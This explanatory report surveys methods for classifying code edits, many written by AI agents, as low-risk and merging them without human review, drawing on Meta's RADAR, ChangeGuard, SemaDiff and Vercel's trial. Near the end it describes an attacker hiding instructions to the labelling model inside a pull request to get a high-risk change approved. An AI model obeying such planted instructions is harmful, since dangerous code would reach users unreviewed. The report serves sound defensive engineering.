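Researchers who predict which commits will cause bugs often use 14 measurements chosen by Kamei and colleagues. As *Raise or Check?* (2026) explains, these cover how widely a change is spread across files, its size, its purpose, the history of the code and the developer's experience. Size is a strong signal of defects. In *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024), over 40% of the largest commits were defective on average. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) found that the number of entries a commit adds to the syntax tree and their depth were among the three best predictors in five of six projects.

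But size is a poor guide to the harmless edits that a team would most like to let through. *The Need for a Fine-grained approach in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) describes a commit that changed 83 files and added 646 lines, all of them comments and copyright notices. In *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025), a predictor flagged a commit that added 20 lines and deleted 20, though its only change was to insert modifiers (keywords such as `final`). The payment edit, by contrast, moves one line. Learned risk scores combine many such signals, but those that rely heavily on size have the same weakness.

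#### Pull requests by agents

Most of these studies describe commits by people, and the evidence on agents is mixed. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025, and had people and an AI model check whether later fixes actually repaired them. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had received such a fix. This is a rough lower estimate of p × m, because it counts only faults that got past the checks and were later found and fixed. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. A pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

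*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite, that people's pull requests were slightly more likely than agents' to contain commits that caused bugs. It identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "fail" in commit messages and automatically traced them back to the commits that caused the bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked each fix and compared agents with people inside the same repositories, so their result deserves more weight. But their 30-day window would miss a fault like the one in Spring Boot, which took almost four months to surface.

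## Ways to classify a proposed edit, and how often they are wrong

A team that wants to merge low-risk edits without review has to classify each edit before anyone reads it. The methods below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest assurance. The strongest ones work for only a few kinds of edit, so a team usually needs several methods.

### The author's label

The easiest method is to accept the classification given by whoever made the edit. LLVM's developers write "NFC" ("no functional change") in some commit messages. According to LLVM's *[docs] Document what "NFC" means in a commit message*, the tag marks a pure refactoring or cleanup.

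In June 2021, the developer Luke Drummond complained on the project's mailing list that twice in one week he had traced crashes or failed checks to commits with this tag. The commits had changed a public interface or the format in which the compiler stores a program while working on it. Lattner (2021), in *"[NFC]" Abuse*, quotes the complaint in a reply.

Mehdi Amini considered the tag right if no test had to change, even if the commit altered an interface. In another message in *"[NFC]" Abuse* (2021), a developer objected that this ignored people who call LLVM from their own programs. Contributors also disagreed about how sure an author must be. One wanted to reserve the tag for changes that can be trivially proven to have no effect. In a reply in the same thread, a contributor argued that a commit message can only describe intent. Some developers write "NFCI" instead, with the "I" standing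 for "intended".

The reply seems right, and it applies to coding agents too. An agent that changes behaviour by accident will in good faith label the edit a refactoring, so the label can't reveal the accident. The label is more useful when an agent calls its own edit a logic change, because the team can then send the edit straight to a reviewer.

### Rules on paths and size

A rule based on file paths or change size needs only the list of changed files and a count of changed lines. Meta once used path rules for its code freezes, periods such as the days around Black Friday when developers may not merge changes. Experts listed the risky paths, and Meta froze every change that touched them. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), this worked poorly because the lists reflected what the experts believed to be risky, someone had to keep updating them,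 and they covered every file on a path, so even a corrected comment had to wait.

A size limit can also miss risky edits, since the payment edit that could charge customers twice only moved one line. Path and size rules are both safer for sending edits to a reviewer than for letting them through. An overlong list of sensitive paths only makes reviewers read a few harmless edits, while an overlong list of harmless paths lets a risky edit merge unread. This could happen with the `.json` files that WordPress VIP's bot approves.

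### Risk scores learned from past incidents

Meta replaced the experts' lists with Diff Risk Score, a model that estimates how likely a proposed change (which Meta calls a diff) is to cause a serious incident. Abreu and colleagues describe two versions of the model.

The older version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a change and turns the total into a probability. These facts include the number of files, the share of each file that changed, the author's experience, the complexity of the files, and whether a file or its folder had been involved in an earlier incident. The formula doesn't use the text of the code, so it could flag an edit that only adds comments if the file had been involved in an earlier incident.

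The newer version is a language model that reads the change. Meta built it in these steps:

1. Collect past changes and mark each one 1 if it caused an incident and 0 if it didn't. At Meta, experts trace the cause of each incident, so these marks should be more reliable than SZZ's guesses.
2. Reduce the number of harmless examples to five for each harmful one. Otherwise, the model could learn to answer 0 every time and almost always be right.
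3. Train the model to read the title, the author's test plan and the changed code, then produce the correct digit.
4. For a new change, take the probability that the model gives to the digit 1 as the risk score.
5. Rank changes by score and hold back those above a chosen threshold.

Abreu and colleagues tested both versions on 181,052 changes from one part of Meta in 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused an incident. The table shows how many of these incidents each version would have caught.

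| Share of changes held back | Caught by the regression | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back the 10% of changes that the language model rated riskiest would catch roughly four times as many incidents as holding back 10% at random. The model did about as well in another part of the company that it hadn't been trained on. But incidents are so rare that nearly all of its alarms were false. Of the roughly 18,100 changes in the riskiest 10%, about 129, or one in 140, caused incidents.

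For automatic approval, the low end of the ranking matters more. The half of the changes ranked safest accounted for about 35 of the 305 incidents, or one in every 2,600 changes, compared with one in 600 overall. Changes with low scores are therefore safer, but not always harmless.

Unlike the other methods, the score estimates the chance of a serious incident, and most changes in behaviour never cause one. An edit like the `getTokenList` one could score low and still break somebody's program. The 2023 results also may not hold for agents' edits, since the training data came from 2022 and early 2023.

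Teams usually set the threshold as a percentile. At Meta, a P20 threshold admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). A percentile shows how a change ranks among others but not how safe it is. If agents made every change riskier and the team recalculated the ranking, 20% of changes would still qualify.

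Meta uses the score in many ways. Meta (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, developers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on its services. It is also developing separate models for configuration changes, another large source of incidents. Amazon Prime Video has also worked on risk assessment, which *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents as a way to manage releases during live events.

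A risk score does little to help a reviewer find the problem. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to highlight risky lines by measuring which parts of a change the model weighted most heavily. For changes that had caused incidents, the two highlighted blocks included a line responsible for the incident 54% of the time and covered 26% of the changed lines on average. Of the 55 developer responses, 48 were negative, although dissatisfied developers may have been more likely to respond. Some complained that the tool highlighted test files and boilerplate. The weights also don't show whether a block raised or lowered the score, so some highlighted blocks may have lowered it.

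### Asking a language model to read the diff

A team can also ask a general language model whether an edit changes behaviour. The model can detect that `discount or 10` treats a discount of zero as missing, which rules based on file paths or edit size cannot.

Meta uses a model in this way as part of RADAR, its automatic approval system. According to Adams and colleagues, the model compares each edit with a list of safe categories, such as formatting, dead code removal and refactoring that doesn't change behaviour. It also looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors and security weaknesses. An edit passes only if all its parts fit safe categories, the model finds no sign of risk, and it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. A team would have to check past decisions to learn how often a rating of 8 is wrong, because the rating isn't a measured probability.

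A model that reads only the diff has no information about callers elsewhere, which was also the main weakness of the model judge in the Rope study. The model doesn't run the code, so someone may still need to verify its answer.

### Matching known refactoring patterns

RefactoringMiner detects refactorings by the structure of a change. Its extension, PurityChecker, also checks whether the refactoring accounts for everything that changed. Suppose an agent moves ten lines into a new method and also changes `>` to `>=`. RefactoringMiner would report an extracted method, and PurityChecker should report that the refactoring isn't pure, because moving code doesn't explain the new operator.

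This check is quick and needs no tests, but it supports only nine types of refactoring and gives no result for others. It also compares only the text and structure of the code. The `getTokenList` edit would be hard for such a tool, because replacing a variable with an expression is a standard refactoring and the danger is in what `Arrays.asList` returns.

### Running both versions

Running the old and new code on the same inputs can prove that an edit changed behaviour, but not that it preserved behaviour. Existing tests often can't do even this, because they never run the changed code. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2025) addresses this with a tool that runs a single Python function without the rest of its program. A function usually needs values from elsewhere, such as a web request or a customer record. The tool uses a small neural network to predict the type of each missing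 value, chooses a value of that type, and gives identical copies to both versions of the function. It then compares their return values, printed output and exceptions, the changes they make to their arguments, and the other functions they call. It repeats this with new values until it finds a difference, up to 300 times.

One of the edits it flagged comes from Scrapy, a program for collecting web pages. Scrapy has a general limit on how many times it retries a request, but a request can set its own limit. A developer used Python's `or` to shorten the code that chooses between the two limits, and described the change in the commit message as a simplification. But if a request set its own limit to 0, meaning no retries, the new version ignored the 0 and used the general limit, just as `discount or 10` ignores a discount of 0. Scrapy's developers noticed and fixed the mistake several days later.

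To measure how often ChangeGuard is right, the researchers collected 299 changes to single functions in ten open-source projects and labelled them by hand. They labelled 131 as behaviour-changing and 93 as behaviour-preserving. They couldn't decide on the other 75, which shows how hard the task is even for people with plenty of time.

ChangeGuard flagged 91 of the 131 behaviour-changing edits, a recall of 69.5%. It wrongly passed 12 and was inconclusive on 28, mostly because it couldn't reach the changed lines in a long function. It also flagged 27 of the 93 behaviour-preserving edits, so 77.1% of its flags were correct (its precision). 21 of those 27 edits had moved, removed or changed a call to another function. ChangeGuard can't run the called function, so it treats any difference in the calls as a change in behaviour.

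The projects' own tests caught only 10 of the 131, or 7.6%. That figure understates how well tests work, since 92 had no usable test results, often because the old commit no longer built. Where the tests did run, they caught 10 of 39, still only about a quarter.

The researchers also asked two OpenAI models to improve functions from the same projects without changing their behaviour. ChangeGuard flagged 87 of GPT-3.5's 187 edits and 143 of GPT-4's 258. The researchers then checked 30 flagged edits from each model by hand and found that 21 of GPT-3.5's and 16 of GPT-4's really did change behaviour, so only about half to two-thirds of the sampled alarms were real. If those samples are typical, roughly 30% of each model's edits changed behaviour, plus any that ChangeGuard missed. Both models are very old, so this estimate is weak evidence about current agents.

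RIdiom, a tool that rewrites Python by fixed rules, did much better. ChangeGuard flagged 5 of RIdiom's 165 edits. In one of them, RIdiom had deleted a loop, apparently because of a bug.

### SemaDiff and its comparison of methods

SemaDiff, the tool that Ayub and colleagues developed, also compares the two versions, but it runs the changed code inside the real project. For each commit to a Java project, it works as follows:

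1. It finds the code that changed and any unchanged code that calls it.
2. It asks a language model, GPT-5 by default, to write a small new class that calls the changed code and compiles with both versions.
3. It asks the model to write tests for the new class and the existing callers, aimed at revealing any difference.
4. It runs the same tests on both versions. If any result differs, it classifies the commit as behaviour-changing.

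The small generated class matters because existing callers can be hard to test. In one project, the only caller of a changed method ran after the program had connected to a mail server, logged in and started to download messages, whereas the generated class called the method directly. Overall, generated classes exposed about 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, while existing callers exposed about 15%.

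#### The commits and their labels

Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on 183 commits from seven Java libraries. They excluded commits whose messages were about bug fixes and kept only those in which RefactoringMiner found a refactoring. The behaviour-changing commits therefore mostly combined refactoring with other changes, which made them harder to recognize than an openly described new feature.

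Three of the researchers labelled every commit independently, then met to discuss 41 ambiguous ones. Each researcher's labels matched the final ones on 88% to 92% of commits. Fifteen of the 41 added something without altering what the program already did, such as making a private method public. The researchers counted every addition as behaviour-changing because other people's code could start to use it, though another team could reasonably have decided otherwise.

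The paper's text gives totals of 95 commits that preserve behaviour and 88 that change it, but its table of projects gives 88 and 95. The published results fit only the table's numbers, so those must be correct.

#### Results

The next table gives the results as counts, most of them calculated from the published percentages. The last four methods didn't run any code. The three language models received the diff and the commit's web address and had to classify the change as behaviour-preserving or not.

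| Method | Changing commits caught (of 95) | Preserving commits wrongly flagged (of 88) | No result (of 183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff with GPT-5 | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 reading the diff | 87 | 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek reading the diff | 82 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 reading the diff | 73 | 17 or 18 | 0 |
| PurityChecker | 32 | 16 | 119 |

SemaDiff raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. This is expected, because it flags a commit only after a test has given different results. It caught 53 of the 95 behaviour-changing commits, or 55.8%, but its reported recall is 58.9%. The higher figure apparently leaves out five of those commits, on which SemaDiff failed to run.

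Some of the commits SemaDiff missed may be additions, because its tests must compile with both versions and so can't normally call a method that only the new version makes public. Recall fell to 50% when DeepSeek wrote the classes and tests, and to about 20% when Llama did, largely because so much of the generated code didn't compile. Randoop, an older rule-based test generator, failed on 45% of the commits.

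The models that only read the diff caught 77% to 92% of the commits that changed behaviour, far more than SemaDiff did. But about one in six of their alarms, or slightly more, were false, and they produced no failing tests to confirm them.

PurityChecker gave no answer for 65% of the commits. It was right on only 38 of the 64 it classified, and it wrongly flagged 16 of the 22 among them that preserved behaviour. Ayub and colleagues describe it as highly accurate within its scope, which their own percentages don't support. The tool is probably poorly suited to these commits, because they come from libraries where refactorings are often mixed with other work, but a team should still test it before relying on its verdicts.

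### What these rates mean for 1,000 refactorings

More than half of the commits in Ayub and colleagues' test changed behaviour. The share should be much lower in a real queue of refactorings, and this affects how useful each method is. Suppose agents submit 1,000 edits described as refactorings, and assume that 5% of them (50) change behaviour.

SemaDiff's tests would catch about 29 of the 50 (58.9%) and miss about 21, or 22 if failed runs count as misses. At the measured rate, they would flag none of the 950 harmless edits.

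GPT-5 reading the diff would catch about 46 of the 50 (a rate of 87/95) and miss about 4. It would also wrongly flag about 170 of the 950 (a rate of 16/88).

| | Changing edits missed (of 50) | Harmless edits flagged (of 950) | All edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 21 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5 reading the diff | 4 | about 170 | about 220 |

So although 84% of the model's alarms were right in the test, only about one in five would be right in this queue, because a much larger share of its edits are harmless and can set off false alarms.

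The team will care most about how many of the edits that pass are false lows. With no check, one edit in 20 would change behaviour, compared with about one in 47 of those that pass the generated tests and about one in 185 of those that pass the model. The model is the better filter if reviewers can read 220 edits in every thousand. The tests save almost all of that work but let through five times as many mistakes.

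All these numbers come from a small sample. If the tests raised false alarms on 2% of harmless edits, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing none in 88 commits. At that rate, the team would see 19 false alarms in its queue. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may be better at reading diffs and writing tests.

#### Combining tests with a model

A team could send an edit to a reviewer if either the tests or the model flags it. It would then miss at most 4 of the 50, and perhaps fewer, because the tests may catch some edits that the model missed. The exact number is hard to estimate because Ayub and colleagues don't report how far the two methods overlap, and GPT-5 may write poor tests for the same edits it misreads. Reviewers would still have to read the roughly 170 false alarms.

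Flagging an edit only if both the model and the tests flag it would eliminate those false alarms, but the team would miss at least the 21 edits that the tests miss, and up to 25 in total. The model would not help the team catch any mistakes beyond those the tests already catch.

Combining the model with the tests is more useful for dividing up the reviewers' work. Of the 220 or so edits that the model flags, 25 to 29 fail a test, which proves that they change behaviour. The team can send these back to the agent with the failing test, without debate. Someone still has to read the remaining 190 or so, because an edit can pass the tests and still change behaviour, as 16 to 21 of these do.

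Neither method would help with a phone app in another repository or records already in a database, unless someone gave it that information.

### Comparing compiled output

A team can classify some edits without estimating by compiling the program before and after the edit, with the same compiler and settings, and comparing the results. If they are identical byte for byte, the computer runs exactly the same instructions, so the team doesn't need a test to show that those instructions behave the same.

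This works well for comments, layout and the names of local variables, which compilers usually discard. But many compilers can include line numbers or variable names to help with debugging, and some builds record the date, so the team has to switch these off or remove them before comparing.

A difference in the compiled code doesn't show that behaviour has changed. Moving three lines into a new function will often produce different instructions that do the same thing. Gröninger and colleagues mention that earlier researchers have tried to judge whether different compiled functions are equivalent. Doing so brings back the uncertainty of the other methods.

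Comparing the compiler's output before and after an edit checks only the code that was compiled. In C, for example, developers can mark code for use only on Windows. If an agent edits that code and the team compiles the program for Linux, the two outputs will match because neither contains the edited lines. The team therefore has to compare every version it releases. Templates, settings files and deployment scripts need a separate comparison.

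### Re-running a tool

A team can check a tool-made edit, such as a formatter's output, by reproducing it. The team runs the same version of the formatter, with the same settings, on the files as they were before the agent's edit, then compares the result with the agent's files. If every character matches, the pull request contains only the formatter's changes.

To check that an edit only changes formatting, the team has to run the formatter on the old files and compare the result with the agent's version. Suppose an agent formats a file and also changes a timeout from 30 to 300. Running the formatter on the old file leaves the timeout at 30, so the comparison reveals the change. Running it on the agent's file would change nothing, because that file is already formatted, and would show only that the layout is right. The formatter's settings should also come from the shared repository, not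 the pull request, since the agent could have edited them.

To extend this to mixed changes, the team runs the formatter on both the old and the new files and compares the results. Most layout differences disappear, and a reviewer can read what is left.

A match shows where an edit came from, but not that the tool is safe. Rope would rename `__new__` the same way every time, and RIdiom would presumably delete the same loop again, so someone has to assess the tool first. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta does this for codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files. If a codemod works entirely by fixed rules, Meta can review it once and then approve its edits without a model reading each one. If a codemod uses a language model, its output can vary, so each edit has to go through the checks separately.

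### Sorting one pull request

Suppose an agent opens a pull request called "Tidy the warehouse export" in an online shop's repository. It has run the formatter on 40 files and has also made these edits:

```diff
 # A clearer name for a local variable
-    w = sum(item.weight for item in order.items)
+    total_weight = sum(item.weight for item in order.items)

 # A different key in the JSON file for the warehouse
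-    record["post_code"] = order.post_code
+    record["postcode"] = order.post_code

 # Lines moved into a function called parcel_price
-    price = 4
-    if w > 2:
-        price = 7
+    price = parcel_price(total_weight)

 # A different default value
-def send(orders, dry_run=True):
+def send(orders, dry_run=False):
```

The pull request's title accurately describes three of its five pieces. A rule based on file type would not separate the pieces, because all the files are Python, and a risk score would give one number for the whole pull request. The team learns more by assessing each piece separately.

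**The formatter's output.** The team runs the formatter on the old and new versions of all 40 files and compares the results. They are identical for 38 files, so the agent changed only the layout of those files. The other two files contain the four edits above. All the other changes are formatting, which is low-risk.

The local rename is also low-risk. Only one function uses `w`, so a tool can check all three conditions for a safe rename.

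The extracted function should give the same price as the old lines for every weight. Comparing the compiled output won't help, because the code now has an extra function call. The team can run both versions on a range of weights, including exactly 2 kg, where a slip from `>` to `>=` would show. If the prices agree, the edit very probably preserves behaviour. Its risk is moderate, because a mistake would charge customers the wrong amount, but the code is short enough to test thoroughly.

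Renaming the JSON key is a behaviour-changing edit, and it is high-risk because parcels could go out without a postcode. The warehouse's own program reads `post_code` from the file and will no longer find that key. Every test in the repository may still pass, especially if the agent updated the tests. A model reading the diff might predict that something depends on the key, but somebody has to find out what.

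The smallest edit in the pull request, which changes the default value of `dry_run` from `True` to `False`, is also the riskiest. When `dry_run` is `True`, the function only lists the orders it would send. Existing code that calls `send(orders)` without setting `dry_run` has therefore produced only a preview, but after the edit the same call sends real orders to the warehouse. Reverting the edit won't bring back parcels that have already left.

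A merge accepts all five pieces together, so the whole pull request is behaviour-changing and high-risk, no matter how many of its lines are harmless. The team can ask the agent to split it. The formatting can be merged first and the rename second, both based on the tool checks. The extracted function uses the new variable name, so it has to follow the rename, and it also needs the price tests. The changes to the JSON key and the default value each need their own pull request, with a title that describes the change and a reviewer who knows who relies on the old behaviour. The team has to rerun the checks on each new pull request, since the agent may have changed something during the split.

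## What happened when low-risk edits merged without a human reviewer

The most direct test of automatic approval is to let some edits merge without a human reviewer and count what goes wrong. Meta has done this on a very large scale, and Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has done it on a smaller one. Both report that the unreviewed changes caused very little trouble. It is much harder to tell whether the automated checks caught the problems a reviewer would have caught or whether the changes were so safe that they didn't need review.

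### Why Meta built RADAR

Adams and colleagues explain that Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could read it. Over one year, the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. The number of significant lines per human-merged diff also rose, by 105.9%. These figures suggest about three times as much code per developer, although they may not cover exactly the same diffs. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

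Many of the agents' diffs come from RACER, a Meta tool that handles routine jobs such as removing dead code, fixing lint warnings and writing tests. Each job has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions and limits. At the time of the study, RACER merged about 3,000 diffs a week, and 59% of its changes merged without human revisions. That is a good record, but the other 41% are a reason to check each diff.

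### Different rules for different sources

RADAR first sorts diffs by who or what wrote them. Diffs from the rule-based codemods that Meta vets only once skip both the risk score and the language model check, while diffs from model-driven codemods have to pass both.

A runbook's diffs can merge without a human reviewer only if, over the previous 60 days, they caused no production incidents and reviewers reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook also needs a minimum number of merged diffs, so that there is enough evidence to judge it. Meta limits how many diffs each runbook can merge per day, from 10 for some to 2,000 for others, and permanently blocks some that have caused incidents or touch sensitive code. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't change the test infrastructure unsupervised.

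Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment if only one has a history of reverts. This is sensible because a track record can reveal problems that nobody spots in the code. But 60 days is too short to show a slow fault like the one in Spring Boot. A track record also reflects the model that wrote the earlier diffs, and a new model might follow the same prompt differently.

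### The order of the checks

A diff from a runbook or a model-driven codemod goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under SOX (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that needs additional reviewers. They also check that Meta has approved the source.
2. The diff's risk score must be low enough. For a runbook with a strong safety record, the safest 50% of diffs qualify. For most other AI sources, only the safest 20% do.
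3. A language model reads the code and compares each change with lists of safe and risky signals.
4. If the diff passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A diff that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. These are the lists for step 3:

| Safe signals | Risk signals |
|---|---|
| Refactoring without a change in behaviour | Code that would take a lot of effort to review |
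| Removing dead code | Substantial structural changes |
| Formatting, documentation and comments | Bugs or logic errors |
| Tidying imports | Slower performance |
| Adding tests, logging or defensive checks | Security weaknesses, such as exposed passwords |
| Updating static resources | |

Some edits in the left-hand column can change behaviour. A defensive check can hide an exception that a caller relies on, and tidying imports can change the order in which modules run. Adams and colleagues are also inconsistent about which changes the model may accept. They write in one passage that every change must fit a safe category, but in another that the model may also accept functional changes it classifies as correct and low-risk.

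The thresholds vary inside Meta too, because each organization can set its own. One organization effectively switches off the risk score for diffs by bots and relies on the language model.

Diffs written by people follow a different route. The author must have a suitable role, the code must have an on-call team, and by default only the safest 5% of diffs qualify. If the diff also passes the language model's check, the author can merge it immediately. A colleague reviews it afterwards unless a stricter second check cancels that review, so people did read some of the diffs that RADAR let through.

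### What Meta reports

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 (62%). At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. Its diffs had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These rates are shares of all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. Some of those may never have merged, and so couldn't have caused an incident. In the worst case, every revert and incident came from the diffs that RADAR merged. If the rates for other diffs count only merged ones, RADAR's rates would then still be lower, but by less than reported, with a revert rate just over half that of other diffs and an incident rate about one thirty-first of theirs.

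Adams and colleagues give only ratios, not the number of incidents. In the 2023 data that Meta used to test its risk score, about one diff in 600 caused an incident. If other diffs still caused incidents at that rate, about one in 30,000 of RADAR's diffs would have caused one, or 18 in total, though this is only a rough guess.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more diffs through without making the system less safe. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible diffs, but they don't give the earlier approval rate. They also don't separate the reverts and incidents into those before and after the change, so the published numbers don't support their conclusion, though it may be right.

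### Why lower rates were to be expected

Because Meta selected RADAR's diffs for being safe, they should have fewer reverts and incidents than other diffs even if skipping review does harm. Suppose that, with human review, easy changes cause 1 revert per thousand and hard changes cause 10. A team stops reviewing the easy ones, and their revert rate doubles to 2 per thousand. That is still only one fifth of the rate for the reviewed changes, so the team might wrongly conclude that skipping review did no harm.

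Selection alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. In Meta's 2023 test of the risk score, years before RADAR, the half of changes ranked safer had roughly one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate. Adding the language model, the excluded areas and the runbooks' records would presumably widen the gap. The comparison can't show whether selection accounts for the whole of the one-fiftieth figure because, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, diffs weren't randomly assigned.

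According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and found that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This appears to mean that a reviewer wouldn't have caught them. If so, it is the best evidence in the paper that the missing reviews made no difference. But the wording is ambiguous, and the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided.

A fair test would send a random half of the diffs that pass all of RADAR's checks to human reviewers anyway, so that the two groups are equally risky before review. Meta has enough diffs to compare at least the revert rates quickly, since reverts are presumably more common than incidents.

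#### The 330% reduction in time

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean something else. DX's developer productivity newsletter *what are code reviews even for* interprets it as 3.3 times faster, which would be a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%.

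The time a diff spent waiting for review or under review fell by a smaller 35%. Selection also affects these figures, since easy diffs probably close sooner with human reviewers too. The researchers describe their method as similar to a difference-in-differences comparison, but they don't publish the model, so it is unclear how much they corrected for selection.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel's trial is much smaller, but it includes low-risk changes that people reviewed. The only account of it comes from Vercel, which sells the agent that approved the changes and so has an interest in a good result.

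According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the trial covered one large repository containing the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Developers opened over 400 pull requests a week, which took an average of 29 hours to merge. Reviewers approved more than half of them without commenting.

Vercel used a Google Gemini model to read each pull request's title, description and diff, and to label the request high-risk or low-risk. The high-risk label covers changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. The low-risk label covers changes to the user interface, styling, tests and documentation, as well as refactorings and features behind a flag that is off. The model has to quote lines from the diff before labelling the request, so that it bases the label on the code and not on the title.

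Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and files with code owners always need a human reviewer.

The company introduced the system in three phases. At first, the labels appeared only as an informational check while the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Then the agent posted its label and reasons on every pull request, with a link for developers to report mistakes. In the last phase, the agent approved low-risk pull requests by itself, though developers could still ask for a review.

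Vercel set its stopping rules before the trial, which is good practice because it is tempting to explain away bad results later. It would stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks of the live site rose above 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system. The revert limit was loose, because reviewed low-risk pull requests had a revert rate of 0.39%, and the rate for low-risk changes could have risen more than tenfold without reaching 5.1%. Vercel also mentions a 1% safety threshold for the unreviewed changes, which would have been a more useful stopping rule.

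The model labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk. It therefore missed 7% to 8% of the changes that matter most, though the fixed rules may have caught some of them. Vercel tuned the model to err towards false alarms rather than misses, but it still defaults to low when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, so it can miss dangers elsewhere in the code, such as in a caller.

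Vercel also considered that an attacker could hide instructions to the model in a pull request. The model can only return a label, and pull requests from authors whom Vercel doesn't trust are never approved automatically. Vercel says that the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk pull request approved automatically. But an attacker would be trying to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk, so the worst outcome could be much more serious.

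### What zero reverts in 671 can show

In the last phase, 671 low-risk pull requests merged without review, and Vercel reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk pull requests got a review, and Vercel reverted two.

None of the 671 pull requests was reverted, but the true revert rate could still be above zero. If each pull request independently has a probability p of being reverted, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 is (1 − p)⁶⁷¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.45%. The trial therefore rules out a revert rate above roughly 1 in 220 with 95% confidence. Vercel gives a limit of 0.6% because it used a slightly more cautious formula.

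Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this calculation. To show that the revert rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 unreviewed pull requests with no reverts (2,995 by the exact formula), or about 4,740 with one revert. Vercel merges about 230 pull requests a week without review, so it would take around three months to reach 3,000.

The comparison with the reviewed group is weaker still. If review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 low-risk pull requests, there would be a 19% chance that both were in the reviewed group. So the trial provides no good evidence that unreviewed changes were safer. Vercel claims only that skipping review made "no measurable difference", which is true, but a trial of this size could easily miss a difference that matters. If the true revert rate were 0.1% with review and 0.2% without, there would still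 be about a one in four chance of seeing no reverts in the 671 unreviewed pull requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling, Vercel would need about 23,500 pull requests in each group, or roughly two years of unreviewed merges.

The two groups also weren't equally safe. Developers chose which low-risk pull requests to send for review, probably the ones they were less sure about, which would make the reviewed group look worse. The comparison is still more informative than Meta's because all 1,184 pull requests had the same label.

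Vercel's reviewers may have been catching some problems, since they asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If the unreviewed ones were similar, a reviewer would have asked for changes on at least six of the 671. None of those led to a revert, but they might have had problems that somebody wanted fixed.

### The dangerous change that a human approved

One change during Vercel's trial caused an incident. It altered a redirect, which sends visitors from one web address to another, in code that handles requests before a page loads. The model had labelled the change high-risk, so it went to a human reviewer, who approved it. Vercel later had to roll it back.

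Vercel concludes that compulsory review was already "theater", because 52% of reviews had produced no comments. The incident shows that human approval doesn't guarantee a change is safe, and it is fair to compare an automated system with real reviewers rather than perfect ones. But the incident is a single case, and it involved a kind of change that Vercel still sends to people. A review without comments also isn't necessarily worthless, because a reviewer who reads a correct change carefully may have nothing to add.

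The effect on the remaining reviews is a better argument for Vercel's system. Reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. On large high-risk changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Hasty approvals of high-risk changes hardly fell, however, from 12.4% to 11.9%. These are before-and-after figures, so something else may have contributed, such as the warning that the agent now posts on each high-risk change.

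### Two meanings of low-risk

Meta and Vercel both describe their unreviewed changes as low-risk, but they don't mean the same thing by it.

| | Meta's RADAR, for most AI-generated diffs | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Safe if the model judges that behaviour stays the same | Low-risk as a category |
| Tests | Added tests are safe | Low-risk as a category |
| Visible changes to pages | No general category | Low-risk |
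| Score learned from past incidents | Usually required | None |
| Large changes | High review effort sends the diff to a person | 100 or more files are high-risk |
| If the model finds no sign of risk | The change must still fit a safe category | Low-risk |

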